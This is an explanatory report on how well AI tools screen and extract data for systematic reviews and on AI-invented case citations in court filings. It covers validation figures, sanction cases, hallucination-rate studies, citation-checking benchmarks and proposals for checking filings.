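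Clear instructions may matter more than the choice of model. *EviStreams* (2026) describes a tool tested on four sets of clinical papers with three families of models. The definitions of the data items affected quality far more than the model did. In *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025), Li, Mathrani and Susnjak had three older models extract data from 58 trials. The models rarely gave wrong values but left many out, and prompts that named the exact outcomes for each topic raised recall by up to 15%. Gartlehner recommends asking for the number and percentage of female participants in each treatment group, with the percentage to one decimal place, rather than just for "female participants".

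With any of these tools, nearly all the remaining work is checking. *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation* reports averages of 4.5 minutes per article for the model alone and 64.5 minutes with human verification, compared with about 240 minutes for human extraction. For the customised ChatGPT, extraction took 27 seconds and human review took 13 minutes, compared with 36 minutes for a person doing the whole job. The time saved depends on how thoroughly the person checks, so the figure means little without the error rate after checking.

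### Errors in the reference standard

Researchers who validate a model usually treat human decisions as correct, although people make mistakes too. In the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, the method with Claude would have scored 77.2%, its rate of agreement with the human method, if the human extractions had been the answer key. It scored 91.0% after adjudicators looked up the disputed items and corrected the key.

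If the model and the answer key make errors independently, and their errors never coincide, then

measured accuracy = (1 − model's error rate) × (1 − answer key's error rate)

A perfect model would score 89% against an answer key with 11% errors. Low scores against uncorrected human data may therefore understate a model's accuracy. Errors in the key can't fully explain the poor result in the glaucoma test, because more than a fifth of the responses were missing.

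However, the adjudicators could not catch mistakes that Claude and the human team shared, because nobody checked the items that matched, and the planned replication won't check them either. Shared mistakes inflate the accuracy of both methods equally, so the comparison between them stays fair, but the true accuracy of both is probably lower than 91% and 89%. Checking a random sample of the roughly 7,200 matching items would show how much lower. If all the items in a sample of 300 proved correct, for example, shared mistakes would affect less than about 1% of the matching items.

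The same problem affects screening. Fagerberg and colleagues had two reviewers reconsider a human decision whenever all ten runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 contradicted it. The reviewers changed five references from relevant to irrelevant. They thought the original authors had listed these as related publications of included trials, so the changes were probably right. But the changes also raised the recall of any model that had rejected the five references, which otherwise could have been at most 95%.

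### What the guidance asks for

Flemyng and colleagues wrote their joint statement for Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish systematic reviews. All four organisations support RAISE, a set of recommendations by more than 30 authors on responsible AI use in evidence synthesis. Under the statement, reviewers may use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the review's methods or integrity, and they remain responsible for everything in the review.

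A team should decide whether and how to use AI when it writes the protocol, the plan for the review. It has to judge whether existing evaluations of the tool cover material similar to its own, since a tool tested only on English or open-access papers may do worse on others. If the team is still unsure, it may need to test the tool on part of its own review first.

The published review should give the tool's name, version and date of use, and explain which steps it affected. It should also give the evidence that the tool is suitable, any checks of its output, its known limitations, and any financial interests the authors have in it. Where possible, the team should publish its prompts and the tool's output. These rules apply whenever AI makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible or what its results were. Authors generally don't need to declare AI help with spelling and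 grammar.

The statement sets no minimum recall or accuracy, but each team has to consider who will use the review and how much error its conclusions can tolerate. This flexibility makes sense because one missed study matters more in a review of 5 studies than in one of 70. But without a minimum, a team can justify a tool by citing one favourable test. Readers could judge such evidence better if teams reported counts, such as 18 of 18 relevant studies found, and not just "100% recall".

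In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, Cochrane's group for rapid reviews, which use shortened methods, tells authors not to let AI carry out any step of a review without human involvement. Cochrane is also testing AI tools itself. According to Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane selects Laser AI and Nested Knowledge for evidence synthesis platform study*, Cochrane chose the two tools from 48 submissions and issued further guidance in March 2026.

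*Efficacy and safety of maternal RSV vaccination*, a recent review of a vaccine given in pregnancy, includes an unusually specific declaration of AI use. It names the model, Claude Opus 4.8, and lists its tasks, which included ranking records for screening and verifying decisions about eligibility and data. It also states that "the human author" made every final decision, but it does not report how often the model was right.

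### Replacing the second person

The main argument for replacing one of the two human reviewers with AI is that reviews are slow. *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* cites an average of 67 weeks and five team members per review. Many teams already save time by having only one person screen the abstracts, and Flemyng and colleagues suggest adding AI as a second reviewer in such cases.

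Whether this works for screening depends on how the team combines the person's and the model's decisions. Suppose the person misses 13% of eligible studies, the model misses 10%, and their mistakes are independent.

| Arrangement | Eligible studies missed |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 13% |
| Two people read everything, and either can pass a record | 1.7% |
| A person and the model read everything, and either can pass a record | 1.3% |
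| The model screens first, and one person reads what it passes | 22% |

A model that reads every record alongside a person can replace the second person with little loss. If their mistakes were independent, even a model with 80% recall would reduce the share of relevant records missed to 2.6%. Their mistakes are not fully independent, though, since an abstract that omits a key detail can mislead both the person and the model. When the model screens first, the result is worse than one person working alone, because the model's misses add to the person's. But only this arrangement gives the large workload reductions in the validation studies. When a person reads every record, the model saves only the second person's time.

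Gartlehner and colleagues used Claude as the first data extractor, with a human checking its work, rather than as a second reviewer. A checker who starts from Claude's table may confirm its values without noticing missing data, which are the most common error. Elicit links each value to its source passage, which makes the value quicker to confirm but doesn't reveal omissions. Human teams appear to have a similar problem, since they make more errors when one person checks another's extraction than when two people extract the data independently.

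The case for replacing one human extractor with a model is strongest for study characteristics, where Cochrane does not require two independent extractions and models do well. The evidence is mixed for outcome data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a recall of 96.4% and a precision of 98.7%, but the customised ChatGPT often disagreed with its human reviewer about statistical results. The averages from the six reviews combine all kinds of data, so they don't show how well models extract outcome data.

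To keep the two extractions independent, one person could extract the outcome data without seeing the model's values, and a second person could settle the differences. *Five methodological considerations* proposes a similar process for judging trial quality. If the two extractions differed as often as in the six reviews, the second person would need to look up fewer than a quarter of the items.

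## Invented case citations in court filings

In court, unlike in most research, an opponent gains by finding mistakes in a document's references. If one side cites a case that does not exist, the other side can expose this and the judge can punish the side that cited it. Even so, courts around the world have dealt with AI-invented citations and similar material in more than 2,300 cases.

In the United States and other common-law countries, judges generally follow earlier decisions on the same legal question. A brief, the written argument a party files, therefore cites past cases to show what the law is. A legal argument may depend on a single case, while the conclusion of a literature review is often still supported if one reference is removed.

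*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) explains the American format for case citations with the example Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). Aves and Shah are the two parties. The decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter, second series, and the passage that supports the lawyer's point is on page 767. Lawyers call that second page number a pincite. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the case in 1993.

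### From the filing to the sanction

The first well-known case was Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury claim against an airline. Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim. Mata's lawyers had only a limited research subscription, so they used ChatGPT to find cases for their reply. The brief they filed cited at least six decisions that did not exist and included invented quotations from them.

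The opposing lawyer is usually the first to look up an invented case, because a lawyer has to read a case to argue against it. If the cited volume and page lead to a different case, the lawyer can search for the parties' names and then check the court's own records. The judge's law clerk, who reviews filings, may repeat the search. If the clerk finds nothing either, the judge can order the filer to produce the case or explain where it came from.

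Mata's lawyers responded to such a challenge by standing by the cases and submitting copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written the copies too, and they cited further invented cases. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. According to Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge punished them for defending the invented cases as well as for the original mistake.

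Castel attached one of the invented decisions, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, to the ruling as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of American law, then loaded its full text, with links from its citations to other invented cases. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), both companies removed the text within days and later began putting warnings on decisions that discuss invented cases.

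Lawyers still make the same mistake after being caught. In Lnu v. Blanche, decided in June 2026, the lawyers filed a motion to correct their errors but did not disclose that they had used AI. The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, fined them $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the judges wrote that the penalty might have been lighter if the lawyers had apologised and disclosed their use of AI in that motion.

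The problem extends beyond small firms and private disputes. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report from November about a senior prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

### Counting the cases that courts notice

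Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for courts. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States. By 23 November the total was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Vaquill counted the US entries from October. People representing themselves were responsible for 885 of them (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Most of the others involved experts, prosecutors or judges. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

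Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, published an analysis of 114 US cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. Of the firms involved, 90% were solo practices or small firms. They may be less able to afford a full research subscription, as in Mata, but the figure means little unless we know what share of all court filings such firms produce.

Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. An invented citation is included only if someone notices it, the court writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. A fake case cited in a lawsuit that settles early may never be recorded. Even the written decisions are hard to collect. In early June 2026, Charlotin had 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had put its warning on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797.

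Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". About 720 of the US cases in June were federal, and Princeton CITP puts the number of civil cases pending in the federal courts in 2025 at 633,000. Known cases of invented citations are therefore rare, but nobody knows how many went unnoticed.

The number of cases may now be falling. Charlotin had recorded 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. He largely credits better AI models for the fall, but some of it probably comes from delays in finding decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, and only 117 of its cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries were older decisions.

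Past delays in adding decisions to the database have been large enough to matter. At the end of December 2025 it held about 712 decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Subtracting the 2026 quarters from the November total now gives 944 decisions through the end of 2025, a third more. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 also grew by a third, it would reach about 500 and the decline would disappear. The decline could still be real, but it will take several months to tell.

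Counts from other countries are much smaller. A British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Charlotin cautions that the database covers the United States especially well because American court records are easier to obtain.

### How often ChatGPT invents a case

Liu and colleagues, at Princeton, tested whether newer models invent fewer cases. They collected filings that contained AI hallucinations and reconstructed prompts that might have produced them. They gave the 92 prompts to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025.

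The models produced more than 8,000 case citations. The researchers looked them up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the volume and page belonged to a case with a different name.

The rate of invented case citations fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from November 2025. At that rate, a brief with 15 case citations contains one invented citation on average. Newer models also cited more cases per document. GPT-3.5 mostly chose famous cases, which other decisions had typically cited more than 500 times. One GPT-4o model chose lesser-known cases, with a median of 105 citations, and these take longer to check.

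The prompts came from filings that had already gone wrong, so the rates may be higher than for ordinary legal work. That doesn't explain the rise, since every model received the same prompts. But the comparison is between the latest model and the best earlier one, so the rise may look larger than it would against a typical GPT-4o model. The comparison also doesn't cover paid models or those released in 2026, so Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the problem will not correct itself is stronger than their evidence.

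Recalling the right case from memory is much harder for a language model than naming a real one. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) describes about 24,000 test questions based on 1,000 US court opinions. Without search, even the best models scored below 7 out of 100 at recovering the correct citations, according to the paper's abstract.

### Five errors, and how many software can find

Liu and colleagues sort bad legal citations into five types, with examples from real filings. One person cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist. A lawyer cited a case called Tinch with the Westlaw number for Dolberry v. Jakob, a corrupted reference. Looking up the citations can expose both errors.

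Finding the other three errors requires the text of the decision. The pincite may lead to a page that does not support the point. The quotation may not appear in the case. For example, someone attributed a quotation to Chambers v. NASCO, a real Supreme Court decision, that does not appear in it. The case may also not support the claim at all. One lawyer cited Blackwell v. Eskin for what a plaintiff must prove about defamatory words, which the decision does not discuss.

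A sixth problem, outside these types, is that a later court may have overturned the case. Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that commercial services called citators track this, but they require paid subscriptions. Free Law Project is building a free one. A citator does part of the open check for legal work.

To test automatic checkers, Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers used ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 texts are case summaries written by older language models, and only 42 of these summaries are correct. More than half of the misrepresented cases in the set come from the summaries.

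The researchers gave each model up to 30 steps per text to search CourtListener and the web and read decisions. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Opus 4.8. The table shows results for the 390 texts held back for testing. The error counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of error | Errors | Found by GPT-5 agent | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
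| Case does not exist | 31 | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and citation do not match | 57 | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 53 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Wrong words in a quotation | 42 | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Case misrepresented | 131 | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors (recall) | 314 | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | | 40.8% | 76.1% |

The GPT-5 agent found every nonexistent case, but its precision implies that it flagged about 385 sound passages alongside 265 real errors, or roughly one false flag per text. Claude Code missed more errors but raised only about 62 false flags. Errors might be a tenth as common in real briefs. If so, and if the number of false flags stayed the same, precision would be about 6% for the GPT-5 agent and 24% for Claude Code.

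These results replace those in the first version of the paper, from May 2026, where Liu and colleagues reported that the agent caught 84.0% of misrepresented cases but only 18.2% of wrong page references, with an overall precision of 47.6%. They blamed missing page numbers in free databases and wrote that it was infeasible to verify page references with public sources. The revised figure of 52.8% suggests that they overstated this obstacle. About a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved had no usable text or lacked page numbers, which is still enough to cause many misses.

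Gaps in CourtListener also cause some of the false flags. The test texts contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them, and the GPT-5 agent flagged 25%. The GPT-5 agent did better because it ran other searches, which confirmed 40 of the citations.

The GPT-5 agent also reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of the texts, often after repeating the same search, even though the typical text contained only two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations. An agent would need a much higher step limit to check such a brief, or would have to check it in pieces.

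The agents also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made before ChatGPT existed. One brief gave a case's volume number as 216 instead of 276. A typing error like this looks the same as a mismatched AI citation, so a flag alone doesn't prove that someone used AI.

### Legal research products

Companies that sell legal research tools have claimed that searching their own databases largely prevents hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested that claim on products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. LLRX's article on the study, *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*, quotes its finding that more than one in six answers from Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI contained false or misleading information, as did a third of those from Westlaw's tool. GPT-4, which the researchers tested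 for comparison, did worse.

These rates are not comparable with GPT-5.1's 6.57% because they count answers rather than citations, and an answer can be wrong in ways that a lookup would miss. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers counted both incorrect answers and "misgrounded" ones, their term for misattribution. Some questions also contained a false premise, such as a mistake about what the law says. The test is therefore a good measure of how the tools handle difficult questions, but the rates may be higher than in routine research.

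Later tests measured different things. A report by Vals AI, which tested tools from July 2025, found that ChatGPT with web search answered 80% of legal research questions accurately. The legal products scored 78% to 81%, and human lawyers scored 69%. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes this report and a trial in which law students used AI for their work. Students with a tool that searched legal sources worked faster without making more errors. Those with o1-preview, which had no search, also worked faster and wrote better analysis, but introduced hallucinations.

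Hicks describes a newer test that Harvey, a legal AI company, ran on AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or conceded points they could have contested. An October 2026 test set, *When Citations Mislead?*, contains 3,396 claims about court decisions, some with plausible details that the decisions never mention. A checker has to label such claims "not found" instead of guessing from general knowledge.

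None of these later tests repeats Magesh and colleagues' measurement on current products, so the 17% to 33% figure is out of date but has no direct replacement. Court records show that the risk remains. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a Westlaw product. Vaquill found that roughly 30 to 40 of the 117 US lawyer cases in Charlotin's database that name a tool involved a product sold to lawyers.

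### The cost to judges and opponents

One federal court called dealing with invented citations an "enormous waste of judicial resources". Other judges have complained that it distracts from the merits of a case. These statements are good evidence that judges find the problem a burden, but they include no estimate of the time judges and clerks spend on it, and no study cited here has measured that time.

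Court orders do show that citations in filings get checked. In Delaware, the court itself discovered invented authorities in a brief, and a judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of the three lawyers involved (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings (Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*), and someone had to check each of them.

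The cost to opponents is easier to put in dollars. A New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered false AI citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). The largest amount that Vaquill found for a US lawyer was $110,204, in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky. Such awards can overstate the cost of checking citations because they may also cover arguments about the sanction. Opponents who find a fake case but don't pursue it recover nothing.

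In Couvrette, the lawyers deleted the invented cases from their brief but kept the statements of law that those cases were supposed to support. The court called this a coverup. Checking only the references in the corrected brief would have missed those statements, because their false citations were gone.

Judges' staff have made similar mistakes. In October 2025, two US federal judges told a senator that staff members had used ChatGPT and Perplexity to draft orders that the judges had since withdrawn because of errors. Errors in an order can do more harm than errors in a brief, because an order decides an issue and other courts may rely on it. The losing side has a reason to look for errors, but a party without a lawyer may not know how.

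### Who should do the checking

The main proposals differ in who has to look up the cases, and when.

| Measure | Who checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | The filer, before filing | A careless filer can sign without checking |
| Copies of cited cases | The filer, before filing | AI can write the copies too |
| Sanctions | The opponent or the court, after filing | The penalty comes after others have done the work |
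| Screening | The court's software and clerks, at filing | It flags real cases that the database lacks |
| Free case law | Anyone, at any time | Someone still has to look up and read the case |

In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed the state's rules so that filers must verify in their filings that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The filer is the person who can check most easily, having chosen the cases, and should have read them anyway. But lawyers who sign a brief already take responsibility for its contents, and the lawyers in Mata still did not check their citations. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for its whole region but declined to adopt it. A certificate may help most with people who represent themselves, because they can learn from it, before they file, that AI invents cases.

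Requiring copies of cases would force the filer to find each one. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) reports Shay Elbaum's proposal to require copies of unpublished cases, which are often the hardest to find. But Mata's lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had invented. A link to an official or independent database would be harder to fake.

Sanctions give filers a reason to check, but the money at stake is often modest. Only 158 of the 587 US lawyer cases that Vaquill counted had a dollar award above $1, and the median of those awards was $3,000. Suppose looking up the cases in a brief takes a lawyer half an hour, and that half hour is worth $150. Avoiding a $3,000 penalty justifies the search only if skipping it brings more than a 5% chance of having to pay. Suspension and lost clients make being caught worse, but a lawyer who expects not to be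 caught may still take the risk.

Judges also differ widely in what they punish. In New York's LeTennier case, a lawyer cited 23 fake cases, many of them after a warning, and argued that 90% of the citations were accurate. The court imposed a $5,000 sanction for the hallucinations (NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*). In a Seventh Circuit case, a dissenting judge complained of "an astonishing number" of wrong and hallucinated citations, but the majority only reminded the lawyer to be careful, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*.

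Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent cases and found that the seriousness of the error sets a baseline penalty, while the lawyer's candour, delay or concealment afterwards often shapes the final one. Lighter penalties for candour are sensible, because a lawyer who admits an error at once saves the opponent and the clerk from searching for a case that doesn't exist. Liu and colleagues worry more that heavy penalties may deter people without lawyers from using AI at all if they have no reliable way to check its output.

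Screening filings would catch fake cases before an opponent spends time on them. Princeton CITP proposes that courts run an automatic check when someone files a document, and clerks already screen some filings by people without lawyers. Free Law Project's software can compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in CourtListener. The main problem is false alarms. Liu and colleagues collected briefs from before ChatGPT, and CourtListener lacked 2,854 of the 27,949 distinct citations in them, or about 10%. At that rate, a brief with 50 real citations would get about five flags.

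If a court rejected filings automatically, people citing real cases could miss deadlines. It would be safer to accept the filing and send the filer a list of unmatched citations, with a few days to supply links or copies. The filer would do most of the extra work, and a clerk would examine only the citations that remained unresolved. Checking for misrepresentation this way is less practical for now, because an agent that raises one false flag per excerpt could raise many in a full brief.

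Free access to case law would make these checks cheaper. The US courts' records system charges by the page, and commercial databases may charge up to $100 for a search. Canada has CanLII, a free database with nearly complete coverage of court decisions since 2001. One Canadian tribunal wrote that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". It would be unfair for an American judge to say the same of Westlaw to someone without a subscription.

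Canadian lawyers also file invented cases, even though they can look up real ones for free on CanLII. In June 2026, an Ontario lawyer who had used invented cases had to pay the legal regulator $31,150 in costs, an amount an expert called the highest of its kind in Canada (Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026)). Free access removes an excuse for not checking, but it doesn't make lawyers check. CanLII also bars automated access by AI agents, so free checking software cannot use it.

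AI companies could do some of the checking before a user sees a citation. Princeton CITP wants free chatbots to verify legal citations automatically, or to decline when they cannot. Users can already connect several popular assistants to CourtListener, which lets the assistants look up real cases. Building this connection into free chatbots would help the people least likely to set it up themselves.
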